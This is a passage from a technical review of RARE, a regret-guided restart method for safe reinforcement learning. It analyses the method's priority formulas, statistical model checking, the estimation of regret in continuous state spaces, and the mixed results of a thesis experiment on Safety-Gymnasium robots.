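Suppose there is one initial state with a value of 0.6, so ψ = 0.6, and let εₚ = 0.2. The archive contains two states, A and B. The last column of the table shows what happens if 1 − E(s) replaces the regret, so that a state gets more practice just because its value is low.

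| State | Value | Best known | Regret | Weight | Chance by regret | Chance by low value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

A has the lowest value, but the best result recorded near it is only 0.4, so more practice there probably won't help much. B has more room for improvement and gets about half of all episodes.

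These chances come from dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, 0.70. The published formula instead divides by the sum of 1 − R̂(s′) + εₚ over all states s′. Here that sum is 2.9, so the three "probabilities" add up to about 0.24 instead of 1. The error probably comes from the earlier formula in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, which correctly uses 1 − E + εₚ in both the numerator and the denominator. Replacing 1 − E with R̂ in the numerator but E with R̂ in the denominator would produce this mismatch. The 2024 workshop version by Gros and colleagues and Scherer's thesis print the same incorrect denominator. Since the denominator is the same for every state, the error does not affect the states' relative chances, and dividing by the correct sum fixes it.

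The limits on ψ also appear in the wrong order. The formula is clip(average, 1 − ψ_max, ψ_min), and both constants are 0.2 in the experiments. If the lower limit comes first, as is usual, ψ would have to be at least 0.8 and at most 0.2, which is impossible. Müller, whose thesis has the same formula, describes ψ_min and ψ_max as the lower and upper bounds, so the intended range is almost certainly 0.2 to 0.8.

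How the program normalizes the weights matters more when the archive is large. Suppose ψ = 0.6 and there are 10 initial and 150 archived states, all with the same regret. If the program divides by the sum over all states, about 4% of episodes (4/94) begin in the initial states. If it normalizes the two groups separately, 40% do. Separate normalization protects much better against forgetting, but the published denominator sums over both groups, which suggests the first method.

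The other variant, RAREPR, changes which past steps the agent learns from. It begins half of its episodes in the initial states and half in archived states, which it picks with equal probability. (The pseudo-code omits the archived half, but the description of the method includes it.) Each recorded step then gets a replay priority based on s₀, the state in which its episode began:

(1 − ψ) · (R̂(s₀) + εₚ)^α if s₀ is an initial state, and
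ψ · (R̂(s₀) + εₚ)^α if it is an archived state.

A larger α makes differences in regret affect the priorities more, and α = 0 would remove this effect. With α = 1, as in the experiments, the priorities in the example are again 0.16, 0.18 and 0.36. If all episodes have the same length, the replay buffer contains twice as many steps from the initial state as from A or B. The agent therefore draws about 37% of its samples from episodes that began in the initial state, 21% from those that began in A and 42% from those that began in B. RAREPR needs a base algorithm with a replay buffer, while RAREID can work with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

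### Results on Racetrack and MiniGrid

Gros and colleagues built both variants on deep Q-learning and compared them with plain deep Q-learning, prioritized replay and Go-Explore. They trained agents for 100,000 episodes on each of three Racetrack maps, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −20 for crashing. The road was more slippery than in the 2020 version of the game. They also trained agents for 40,000 episodes on a MiniGrid task, in which an agent must cross a grid to reach a goal, opening a door and avoiding randomly moving obstacles on the way.

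| Problem | States | States in RARE's archive | Limit of Go-Explore's archive | Chance that an acceleration fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River-deadend | up to 99,764 | 127 | 509 | 0.50 |
| Maze | up to 155,136 | 151 | 606 | 0.25 |
| Hansen-bigger | up to 299,008 | 292 | 1,168 | 0.25 |
| MiniGrid | about 30 billion | 17 | 69 | none |

RARE evaluated only a tiny fraction of the states, about one in a thousand on the Racetrack maps. MiniGrid has 30 billion states, mostly because of the many positions its moving obstacles can take, and the archive held 17 of them.

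On Gros and colleagues' example Racetrack map, deep Q-learning reached the goal with probability 0.50, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. RARE clearly improved on the other two, but a car that fails in 26% of its attempts is hardly safe. Some of those failures may be unavoidable on a slippery road.

Both variants of RARE also outperformed the other methods on Maze and Hansen-bigger. On River-deadend, which deep Q-learning already handles well, RARE did about as well as the baselines. In MiniGrid, deep Q-learning and prioritized replay never found the goal. Go-Explore found it, but RARE did clearly better.

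The averages include only training runs in which the agent learned to reach the goal, which can make an unreliable method look good. Suppose one method succeeds in a single run out of five and then reaches the goal with probability 0.9, while another reaches it with probability 0.7 after every run. The reported averages would be 0.9 and 0.7, but over all five runs they would be 0.18 and 0.7. Without the number of failed runs, readers cannot tell which method benefited from excluding them. The exclusion does not affect the finding that deep Q-learning failed completely in MiniGrid. DSMC measured each goal-reaching probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, but this precision applies to one trained policy and does not account for variation between training runs.

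Gros and colleagues then tested whether the regret estimate was useful. They designed a map called Maze-extended, in which narrow passages connect an alley at the bottom to the rest of the track. Because the road is slippery, even the best policy is less likely to reach the goal from the alley than from elsewhere. Go-Explore practised almost evenly across the rest of the map and found no solution in the alley. A version of RAREPR without regret solved the alley but kept returning to it, because the alley's values stayed low however much the agent practised. With regret, RAREPR spent less time there. RAREID achieved a higher return and was more likely to reach the goal with the regret estimate than without it.

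State A in the worked case is in this situation, and it shows that the mechanism works as intended. Gros and colleagues built the map to bring out this effect, so the result does not show how large the benefit would be on an ordinary map. Where every state has roughly the same best achievable value, the states with low value are also the states with high regret.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AlphaZero as well, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. They add a network that learns to recognize high-regret states, then restart games from those states. They object that an earlier method for restarting AlphaZero treated all past states alike, regardless of how much the program could still learn from them.

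### Putting the agent in danger on purpose

Gros and colleagues call their approach "risk-confronting exploration". RARE sends the agent to the states where it currently performs badly. Other methods keep the agent away from states that appear unsafe, so unlike RARE, they need a way to recognize such states. If they learn to recognize them, they may make mistakes and keep the agent out of parts of the state space that a good policy needs. A policy that has always avoided danger may also perform badly in dangerous states.

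The stored states are risky rather than strictly unsafe, because a crash ends the episode. Some may be doomed, meaning that any episode started from them ends in a crash. Even if the program correctly estimates the regret of a doomed state as 0, the minimum priority of 0.2 gives it one sixth of the weight of an archived state with the maximum regret of 1, so RARE continues to start some episodes from doomed states.

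As far as harm during training is concerned, RARE is not safe exploration in the physical sense. Even at the finished policy's failure rate, about 26,000 of the 100,000 training episodes on the illustrative map would have failed. The evaluation stages would add more failures, since they repeatedly run the policy from the states it handles worst. Without a restore function, a physical car would also have to drive itself into each dangerous situation before it could practise there. Scherer therefore expects RARE to have worse safety figures than its baselines during training, and hopes for better ones only afterwards.

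RARE is therefore a way to train a safer policy in simulation, and its value depends on how closely the simulator matches the machine. The error bound from DSMC covers only chance variation between simulated runs. Suppose the simulated car can brake at 2 m/s² but the real one can brake at only 1.5 m/s². At 9 m from the wall and 5.5 m/s, a good policy would pass every test because the simulated car can still stop, but the real car would need just over 10 m and would hit the wall.

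## Estimating the regret at one state from samples

RARE trains more on states with a high estimated regret, so its performance depends on how well it estimates V∗(s) − Vπ(s), the best achievable value minus the current policy's value, which is never negative. Gros and colleagues apply the same subtraction to any quantity E that a simulator can measure, such as the probability of reaching the goal. They describe E∗ as the value of E under the optimal policy. If "optimal" means earning the highest return, a cautious driving policy could reach the goal more often than the optimal policy, and its regret would be negative. E∗ therefore has to mean the best achievable value of E itself.

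Running the policy measures only the second term. Suppose the car is 9 m from the wall at 5 m/s and the current policy stops in time in 70% of runs. More runs will make the 70% estimate more precise, but they won't show that full braking would have stopped the car every time. A formula gives that answer for the car, but there is usually no such formula for a robot with two dozen sensor readings, and if the best policy were already available, training would be unnecessary.

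### Measuring the current policy

DSMC measures the second term. It needs a model of the task that a program can execute, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out. Repeated runs from s differ only by chance, and their average Ê(s) satisfies

P(|Ê(s) − Eπ(s)| > ε) < κ,

where ε is the tolerated error and κ limits the probability of exceeding it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always sufficient if each result lies in a range of width w:

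n ≥ w² · ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

For a probability, each run counts as 0 or 1, so w = 1. Halving the error or doubling the range quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, so measuring a policy from one stored state takes no more runs when the state is a list of real numbers.

The table gives the formula's results for the settings of Gros and colleagues and of Scherer, who all use κ = 0.05. The results for Scherer's two tasks rest on the assumption that returns stay within the range used to scale them.

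| Quantity | Range w | Error ε | Sufficient runs per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal probability, during training | 1 | 0.05 | 738 |
| Goal probability, final test | 1 | 0.01 | 18,445 |
| Racetrack return, during training | 120 | 4 | 1,660 |
| Racetrack return, final test | 120 | 1 | 26,560 |
| Scherer's *Circle* task, return during training | 32.5 | 1 | 1,949 |
| Scherer's *Goal* task, return during training | 45 | 0.5 | 14,940 |

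On the Hansen-bigger map, the archive holds 292 states. At 738 runs per state, one evaluation stage would take about 215,000 runs, compared with 10,000 training episodes between stages.

A program can often stop earlier by computing a confidence interval from the results so far. Scherer mentions such intervals as one way to obtain the guarantee, and sets a minimum of 10 runs per state. A minimum that low is risky with the usual textbook interval, whose width depends on how much the results vary. If the first 10 runs all succeed, the interval has zero width and the program stops, but a policy that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding 10 times in a row. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that many tools use unsound statistics and give wrong results more often than their stated error rates.

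The formula requires a known range for the returns. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a return can lie between 0 and 100, so keeping ε at 0.05 would take about 7.4 million runs. Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of the whole distribution of returns. With 738 runs, the estimated probability of a return below x is within 0.05 of the true probability for every x at once, with 95% confidence. This is more useful for safety than an average because it also bounds how often very bad episodes occur.

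The 95% confidence applies to each state separately. Among 292 states, up to 15 estimates on average could be off by more than ε. To have 95% confidence that all 292 estimates are within ε, the program could divide κ by 292, which raises the number of runs per state from 738 to 1,874.

The guarantee does not cover E∗, however many runs the program makes, so RARE estimates regret but does not bound it. Suppose the policy's value is 0.4 and no policy can do better, but the program uses 0.9 as the achievable value. It will report a regret of about 0.5 when the true regret is 0, even if DSMC measures the 0.4 perfectly.

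### Failures too rare to count

An error of 0.01 is small for a policy that fails in a quarter of its runs, but it is ten times the failure rate of a policy that fails once in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001 takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Estimating a rate of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 runs, and a rate of one in a million takes about a thousand times as many. Hoeffding's formula would require 184 million runs for the rate of 0.001, because it does not account for the low variance of rare events.

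This limits RARE as the policy improves. Once the policy fails in fewer than 5% of runs from every archived state, tests with ε = 0.05 no longer reliably show which states still need practice.

Importance splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose the strength of the brakes varies randomly from step to step, and one approach in 1,000 ends in a collision with the wall. The program can score danger as the share of the remaining distance that the car would need to stop, v²/(2bD), using the average b. It starts 1,000 runs and stores the state whenever a run first reaches a score of, say, 0.8. It then starts 1,000 new runs from the stored states and stores the states in which these first reach 0.9. Finally, it starts another 1,000 runs from those states and counts the collisions. If one run in ten gets through each stage, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 ×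 0.1 = 0.001.

An ordinary simulation of 3,000 runs would produce about three collisions, with a typical error of 58% of the true rate. With splitting, about 100 runs get through each stage and the typical error is about 16%, if the runs within a stage are nearly independent. The method depends on the danger score. If the car can also crash by skidding sideways at low speed, this score doesn't reflect that danger, and the program may miss those crashes altogether.

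Gros and colleagues consider their restarts related to importance splitting, but say the two are hard to compare because splitting assumes knowledge of the state space and RARE does not. Splitting estimates the failure rate from the original start by multiplying the stage probabilities, whereas RARE uses restarts to change what the agent trains on. A simulator that can restore states for RARE could also run importance splitting in the evaluation stages.

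### Stand-ins for the best achievable value

Much of the work on estimating regret comes from unsupervised environment design, in which a program chooses the "levels" an agent trains on, such as maze layouts or race tracks. The regret of a level is the best achievable return on it minus the agent's own return. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that the best achievable return differs between levels, so nobody can know the true regret without an oracle. They describe two scores that do not require one.

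Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces the best achievable return with R_max, the highest return the agent has earned on the level so far:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)).

V(sₜ) is the value that the agent's network predicts for the state at step t, and T is the length of the episode. Positive value loss uses only the network's errors:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0), where δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ).

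The constant λ sets how far ahead the errors count. If λ and γ are both 1, the inner sum is the return earned from step t onward minus the predicted return, so PVL is high where the agent did better than expected. Jiang and colleagues call PVL highly biased because it depends on the current policy, which may be poor. If the agent always crashes and the network correctly predicts this, PVL is 0 no matter how much a better policy could achieve.

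Another option is to train a second agent and use its return as a stand-in for the best possible return. An earlier method, PAIRED, does this and uses a third program to design levels that widen the gap between the two agents' returns. In a car-racing test by Jiang and colleagues, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the second agent.

RARE adapts MaxMC by replacing the network's prediction with a DSMC measurement and the best single episode with the best measured average. The second change matters when outcomes depend on chance. For example, the Racetrack car that needs all four of its braking actions to take effect can stop with a probability of at most 66%. After one lucky run, R_max corresponds to certain success, so MaxMC would give a regret of 0.34 even for a perfect policy. The average over many runs would be near 0.66, which would put the regret near 0.

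RARE's estimate can be above or below the true regret, depending on where E_best, the best value on record, comes from. If an earlier policy achieved E_best from the same state, the best achievable value must be at least as high, so the estimate is a lower bound apart from sampling error. If no nearby state has a record, E_best defaults to 1 and the estimate is an upper bound. If E_best comes from a neighbour, the estimate may be too high or too low. The estimate can also be negative, because E_best covers only earlier evaluations. For example, a policy that has just improved from 0.6 to 0.7 has an estimated regret of −0.1 until the program rescales all regrets to lie between 0 and 1.

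The first time RARE evaluates a state from which the agent always fails, it estimates a regret of 1 because it has no earlier results to compare with. If the agent still fails every time at the next evaluation, the best value on record is 0, so the estimated regret is also 0. After one round of practice, a hard but recoverable state therefore gets the same estimate as one from which failure is unavoidable, unless the agent has done better from a neighbouring state. Only the minimum priority then keeps the hard state in training.

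### Whether such scores track true regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested MaxMC and PVL on JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot controlled by continuous speed commands crosses an 11 m by 11 m map. They took the best agent trained by prioritized level replay (PLR), a method that stores high-scoring random levels for further practice. They then collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1 and computed both scores for each.

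JaxNav is deterministic, so a perfect policy would solve every solvable level every time, and regret is essentially 1 minus the success rate. A score that tracks regret should fall as success rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. PVL varied so much that levels the agent had already solved could score as high as those it was still learning. As a result, the agent could already solve the median level in PLR's MaxMC buffer 98% of the time, averaged over training. The figure was 100% with ACCEL, which also mutates high-scoring levels to make new ones.

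When Rutherford and colleagues chose among solvable levels by 1 minus the success rate, which is the regret on such levels, the agent did as well as with the best method they tested. The same score performed poorly when they included unsolvable levels, because it favoured them. The version of RARE without regret had a similar problem in the alley of Maze-extended.

They suspect that the scores failed because the network predicted values badly when the robot could sense only part of the map. If so, RARE should be less vulnerable, because it estimates the policy's value by simulation. But it still lacks the best achievable value, and the JaxNav experiments did not test RARE's substitute for it.

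Rutherford and colleagues replace regret with "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Learnability is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and only about 0.02 at 98%. It is also 0 for a level that the agent never solves, even if the level is solvable. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that learnability equals the variance of the return when each episode returns 0 or 1. This is a reason not to use it on a slippery road, where the Racetrack car above would have a learnability of 0.22 even under a perfect policy, because the road itself makes the outcome vary. Rutherford and colleagues restrict the method to deterministic tasks.

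A program that always trains the agent where regret is highest can choose poorly even if it knows the true regret. Suppose two cars give identical sensor readings but one has weaker brakes. The agent must choose the same action in both, so it may have to accept some regret in at least one. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can then stall, because the program keeps selecting levels whose regret cannot fall further while the agent could still improve on others.

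More recent work tries to improve the estimates. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) break regret into several terms and argue that PVL covers only the error in the value estimate. They add a term for a learned model's error in predicting the next state. On maze tasks, agents trained this way solved 22% more test levels than agents trained with ACCEL after the same number of updates, using 6% more computing time. This is good evidence that the method chooses useful levels, but weaker evidence that it estimates regret accurately. On a wet road, the next state stays hard to predict even when the policy is perfect, so the added term would stay above zero when the true regret is zero.

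Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, start from a lower bound on the best achievable value:

V∗(s₀) ≥ maxₜ [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗVπ(sₜ)].

In a deterministic world, the agent could repeat the actions that led to sₜ and follow its current policy from there. Suppose s₀ has a value of 0.3, and an exploratory action leads to a state with a value of 0.8. Ignoring discounting and rewards along the way, the regret at s₀ is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Unlike MaxMC, this bound doesn't require the agent to have completed a successful episode from s₀.

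The bound holds only if the values are exact, and a network that overestimates them can give unsolvable levels a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved, which gives up some of the advantage. Their score still outperformed PVL and MaxMC in their tests. Random outcomes would also invalidate the bound. If an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0.8 or one worth 0.2, its true value is 0.5, but a lucky run makes its value look like 0.8.

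In a deterministic simulator, DSMC could estimate the missing values with extra runs. If the estimates were 0.3 and 0.8, each accurate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the regret would be at least 0.4 with at least 90% confidence.

A common objection to scores based on simulated returns is that they take a lot of computing. *PACE* (2026) raises this objection and adds that the scores have high variance, though they avoid the bias of value errors. It instead uses changes in the network's parameters, which take less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge.

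### Borrowing values when no state recurs

On a grid, a program can look up the best value recorded for a particular state. A continuous state almost never recurs, so the program has to use the best value recorded within some chosen distance of it.

In the doomed state at 9 m and 7 m/s, the regret is 0 if value means the probability of avoiding the wall. If the neighbourhood has a radius of 2, counting metres and metres per second equally, it includes the state at 9 m and 5.5 m/s, from which a good policy always stops in time. RARE uses that state's value of 1 and so estimates a regret of 1 for the doomed state. Further practice cannot correct this mistake, because the car will always hit the wall from there. Scherer keeps the best value for each cell of the map regardless of speed, which can cause the same error.

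With a radius of 0.01, there will rarely be any precedent, and the estimate becomes 1 − E(s), as in the version of RARE without regret. For a doomed state, a neighbourhood that is too wide or too narrow produces the maximum regret.

No fixed radius is safe at the braking limit itself. At 9 m, the best achievable value drops from 1 at 6.0 m/s to 0 at any higher speed. Because of this jump, the best achievable value has no finite Lipschitz constant. If it had a known constant L, the program could subtract L times the distance to the neighbour from the borrowed value to make it reliable, as SafeMDP does for its safety measurements.

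Randomness can make the jump less abrupt. Suppose the brakes differ from one episode to the next, with b spread evenly between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s². The best achievable probability of stopping from 9 m then falls from 1 at 5.85 m/s to 0 at 6.15 m/s, with a slope of at most 3.4 per m/s. Using samples from a state 0.05 m/s slower overstates the best value by at most 0.17. An engineer would still need to know how steep the slope is, and it is steepest where an error matters most.

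### Choosing a distance

The distance measure is also a choice. Gros and colleagues use the Euclidean distance between lists of numbers. They note that it suits physical quantities such as coordinates and velocities, but that other representations may need a different measure. The units matter even for physical quantities. If the program records position in kilometres, two cars 100 m apart at the same speed count as almost identical.

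Some readings need special treatment. The *Car* robot reports the orientation of its rear wheel as a quaternion, a list of four numbers. Reversing the sign of all four numbers gives the same orientation, but the Euclidean distance between the two lists is the largest possible.

For the braking example, v²/D is a much better basis for comparison. It is about 2.8 both at 9 m and 5 m/s and at 36 m and 10 m/s, and in both cases the car would need 69% of the available distance to stop. The program can compute it without b. But finding such a quantity requires knowing which physical facts determine whether the car can stop, and few people could write one down for a robot with many joints.

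### What a small archive can cover

Scherer's archive holds 25 states, enough for a five-by-five grid over two position coordinates. Adding two velocities, a heading and a turning rate makes six dimensions, and a grid with only two values in each would need 64 states. Saia (2025), in *Adaptive Restart Distributions for Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, stores up to 1,024 states for restarts in continuous tasks, enough for two values in each of ten dimensions.

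The *Car*'s own readings have 24 dimensions, and in a space with that many dimensions almost all points are far apart. If each reading runs from 0 to 1, neighbourhoods of radius 0.5 around 1,024 states cover less than one eight-millionth of the space. This figure overstates the problem, since a robot's readings depend on one another and the agent visits only a small part of the space. The archive needs to cover only the states that occur, but nobody knows in advance how many dimensions those states effectively occupy.

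The accuracy of a borrowed value also depends on which states the archive keeps. In one of Saia's variants, a new state can replace a randomly chosen old one if the new state's average distance from the others is greater. This favours states at the edges of the explored region. RARE's maximal distance strategy spreads its states more evenly. Neither rule specifically adds states at the braking limit, where a borrowed value is most likely to be wrong.

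Sparse coverage harms scores based on value errors too. Saia warns that a value network interpolates between the states it has trained on, and becomes unreliable when restarts place the agent in distant, unconnected regions. In a simple navigation task, an agent without restarts made no measurable progress in 600,000 steps. With one extra starting point it learned to reach the goal, and with three it learned faster, but its success rate then fluctuated. Saia attributes this to inconsistent value estimates, which is plausible, but the experiment did not measure the errors in those estimates. Gaps between stored states do not affect a value measured by simulation, so the extra runs are worthwhile when the archive is sparse.

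### Learned representations

Gros and colleagues plan to replace the raw state with a latent representation, a shorter list of numbers computed from it by a neural network. They expect this to improve the choice of archived states and the estimate of the best achievable value. Scherer suggests an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and learns to reconstruct it. Fewer dimensions would help with coverage, but an autoencoder may not help at the braking limit. The readings at 5.9 m/s and 6.1 m/s are almost the same, so an autoencoder can give the two states nearly the same latent representation and still reconstruct both well.

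Saia also measures distances between the policy network's internal activations, which should bring states closer together if they call for similar actions. This could also hide the limit, because full braking is the right action on both sides of it. The policy network changes during training, so the program has to recompute the representations of stored states, or it will compare distances from different stages of learning.

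Lee (2025), in *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments*, encodes an agent's behaviour in a state instead of the state itself, in order to detect irreversible states without task-specific knowledge. The resulting algorithm needed fewer manual resets than earlier ones. Encoding behaviour is a more promising way to compare states near the braking limit, where a car at 5.9 m/s can stop but one at 6.1 m/s hits the wall. However, it can separate these states only after the agent has learned to brake, because an untrained agent crashes from both.

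## RARE in continuous control: the experiment and its results

The direct test of RARE with real-valued states and actions is Scherer's bachelor's thesis, submitted to Saarland University in April 2025. It is closely tied to the original work, since one of its two examiners, Verena Wolf, co-wrote the RARE paper, and Gros and colleagues supplied the code for the DSMC tests. Scherer concludes that RARE can make the finished policy safer in continuous spaces. The results support this for some combinations of robot, task and base algorithm, but in the better-tested of the two tasks, RARE lowered the chance of survival as often as it raised it.

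Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. In a 2025 master's thesis from the same university, *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Sauer trained agents on some of the same tasks but did not include RARE. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai et al., 2026) uses regret to choose restarts in board games, where the moves are discrete.

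### Fitting RARE to motor commands

Scherer replaced deep Q-learning with two algorithms whose networks produce motor commands directly. PPO learns only from its current policy's episodes and limits how far each update can change that policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also learns from older steps in a replay buffer and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Scherer added RAREID, the variant that changes where episodes start, to both algorithms. RAREPR needs the replay buffer, so Scherer added it only to SAC.

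Safety-Gymnasium had no function for restoring a state, so Scherer changed the simulator to save and reload the full physical state. This includes joint positions, joint velocities and the last control signals, because what happens next depends on the robot's speed and the state of its motors as well as its position. For tasks with randomly placed objects, the program also restores their layout and the random seed.

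The program keeps an archive of 25 states, choosing the state with the largest value error in each map cell. Every 50,000 training steps, it evaluates the policy from the archived states and from the normal start. If episodes last 1,000 steps, the agent trains for only 50 episodes between evaluations, about two for each of the 26 starting states. Gros and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes between evaluations, enough for about 34 per archived state even with their largest archive.

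Scherer also lowered the minimum priority from 0.2 to 0.01. This reduced the weight of an archived state with an estimated regret of 0 from about 17% to about 1% of the weight of a state with the maximum regret. The agent spends less time practicing from states it cannot recover from, but it can also almost stop practicing from hard, recoverable states that it has never survived.

Any safety cost ends the episode, so PPO and SAC need no separate way of handling costs. The evaluation stages measure the return instead of the probability of reaching a goal, because one task has no goal and the other has an endless series of them. RARE therefore directs practice to states where the agent could get a higher return, whether or not it could also crash less there. For example, a slow but safe policy can have high regret. Scherer notes that small changes to the code would let RARE use the survival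 probability instead, which is the chance of finishing an episode without a violation.

### Circle and Goal

Scherer used the *Car* and a simpler robot called *Point*, which has one motor for moving forwards or backwards and another for turning. In the *Circle* task, the reward increases with the robot's anticlockwise speed and with its closeness to a circle of radius 1.5. Level 0 has no obstacles, level 1 has walls 1.125 units to the left and right of the centre, and level 2 adds walls above and below. The path with the highest reward therefore runs beyond the walls. A robot circling at a distance of 1.125 earns 1/(1 + 0.375), or 73%, of the full reward for the same speed.

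In the *Goal* task, the robot drives to a target, and a new target appears elsewhere each time it reaches one. The task ends after 1,000 steps or at the first violation. Level 0 has no hazards. Level 1 has eight forbidden areas and a harmless vase, and level 2 has ten forbidden areas and ten vases that the robot must not touch.

In both tasks, Scherer compared the original reward with a version that subtracts 2.5 for any safety violation, or "crash". The original *Goal* reward gives points for getting closer to the target and for reaching it. A sparse version gives points only for reaching a target (1, 5 or 10 each) and also subtracts 2.5 for a crash. Training took one million steps for *Circle* with the original reward and five million for everything else. Scherer trained each algorithm five times per *Circle* setting, with different random seeds, but only once per *Goal* setting.

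Every ordinary episode began at the centre of the map. Scherer chose this because restarts should help most when the normal starting states cover little of the state space. This setup should favour RARE, so tasks with more varied starts might show a smaller benefit.

### Circle: steadier in places, no safer overall

On level 0, where there was nothing to hit, PPO earned 20.71 with the *Car* and RAREID-PPO earned 20.45. On level 1, RARE made training results more consistent. Across the five runs, the standard deviation of the survival probability fell from 0.22 to 0.06, and that of the episode length from 43 to 24 steps. The average return, episode length and survival probability were all slightly worse with RARE. Someone who can train only once might still prefer RARE here, because a very bad result seems less likely.

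A single bad run could account for PPO's wide spread. For example, four runs with a survival probability of 0.95 and one with 0.45 have a standard deviation of 0.22. If survival followed a normal distribution, two equally reliable algorithms would differ this much in spread about 3% of the time. The levels with walls give 24 comparisons between RARE and its baselines, and if these were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one showed such a difference by luck. RAREID-PPO also had a smaller spread than PPO with the *Car* on level 2 and the *Point* robot on level 1, which makes luck less likely. However, its spread was much larger than PPO's with the *Point* robot on level 2.

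The averages are also uncertain. With standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.06 and five runs each, the difference between two average survival probabilities has a standard error of about 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1, Scherer would have needed about 40 runs of each algorithm.

The table shows whether each version of RARE had a higher or lower average survival probability than the plain algorithm it was built on.

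| Robot and level | Reward | RAREID-PPO | RAREID-SAC | RAREPR-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Car*, level 1 | original | lower | higher | higher |
| *Car*, level 2 | original | higher | higher | higher |
| *Point*, level 1 | original | higher | higher | higher |
| *Point*, level 2 | original | lower | lower | lower |
| *Car*, level 1 | crash penalty | lower | lower | higher |
| *Car*, level 2 | crash penalty | higher | higher | lower |
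| *Point*, level 1 | crash penalty | lower | lower | lower |
| *Point*, level 2 | crash penalty | similar | lower | similar |

RARE was higher in 11 comparisons, lower in 11 and similar in two. The table omits the size of the differences, some of which are tiny, but it does not support a general claim that RARE is better. The evidence for RARE is strongest with the original reward, where it was higher in eight of 12 comparisons.

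RARE failed most clearly with the *Point* robot on level 2. Under the original reward, plain SAC had an average survival probability of 1.00 (standard deviation 0.01), and both RARE versions were considerably less safe. Scherer suspects that one bad run out of five pulled the averages down. That could explain the result for any one algorithm, but all three versions of RARE did worse than their baselines on this level, so each would have needed its own bad run. A systematic cause seems at least as likely.

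One possible cause is too little practice from the real start. An agent with a return of 20 has a value of about 0.7 on the scale Scherer used. With one initial state, 25 archived states and equal regrets, RAREID would then begin 30% of episodes at the real start if it normalized the two groups separately, but only about 2% if it normalized them together. In the formula printed in the thesis, the constants 0.2 and 0.8 make both limits on ψ, the factor that balances the two groups, equal 0.2, so joint normalization would give the real start about 14% of episodes. When plain SAC already survives every time, practice from other states cannot improve its survival and may cause it to forget what it has learned.

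With the crash penalty, RARE was higher in only three comparisons. According to Scherer, the penalty improved the baselines and left less room for RARE to improve on them. But these runs were also five times as long, so the baselines may have had time to catch up. In that case, RARE would speed up learning without making the final policy safer. Training with the original reward for five million steps would distinguish between the two explanations.

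As Scherer had expected, RARE crashed more than its baselines during training in some settings, including when PPO was used with the crash penalty. With the original reward on level 2, however, RAREID-PPO crashed less often than PPO for both robots. Scherer suggests that the agents quickly learned to handle the difficult states. The archive may also have contained fewer dangerous states than expected, since the program selected states by value error and return.

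### Goal: more targets reached, and more crashes

The most striking result came from the *Car* on level 2 with the sparse reward and targets worth 5.

| Algorithm | Return | Survival probability | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.30 | 0.85 | 929 steps |
| RAREID-PPO | 5.58 | 0.36 | 524 steps |

The plain PPO agent was safer mainly because it did very little. Adding 2.5 to the return for each crash and dividing by 5 gives about 0.3 targets per episode for PPO and 1.4 for RAREID-PPO, so both agents crashed about 0.45 times per target reached. This ratio is rough, especially for PPO, because the measured return could be off by up to 1. Still, it suggests that RARE helped the agent find targets, as it did in MiniGrid, without teaching it to reach them more safely.

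When a target was worth only 1, every algorithm had a negative average return on level 2, and Scherer attributes the high survival rates to inaction. The same calculation helps explain this. At 0.45 crashes per target, an agent loses about 1.1 to crashes for every 1 it gains from targets, so standing still gives a higher return. A survival probability can show that a policy is safe at its task only if the policy also performs the task. Sauer found a similar case in a simple driving task, where an algorithm called SPICE stayed safe by keeping away from an obstacle and never reached the goal.

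The best evidence for RARE in this task comes from SAC with the crash penalty, where RAREID-SAC had the highest survival probability with both robots on both levels. But all the returns on level 2 were so low that the robots may have stood still when the layout was difficult. In the sparse task with the *Point* robot on level 2, RAREID-SAC and SAC had almost identical survival probabilities of 0.70 and 0.71. RAREPR-SAC had 0.62, but that difference is smaller than the permitted error of 0.1 in each measurement.

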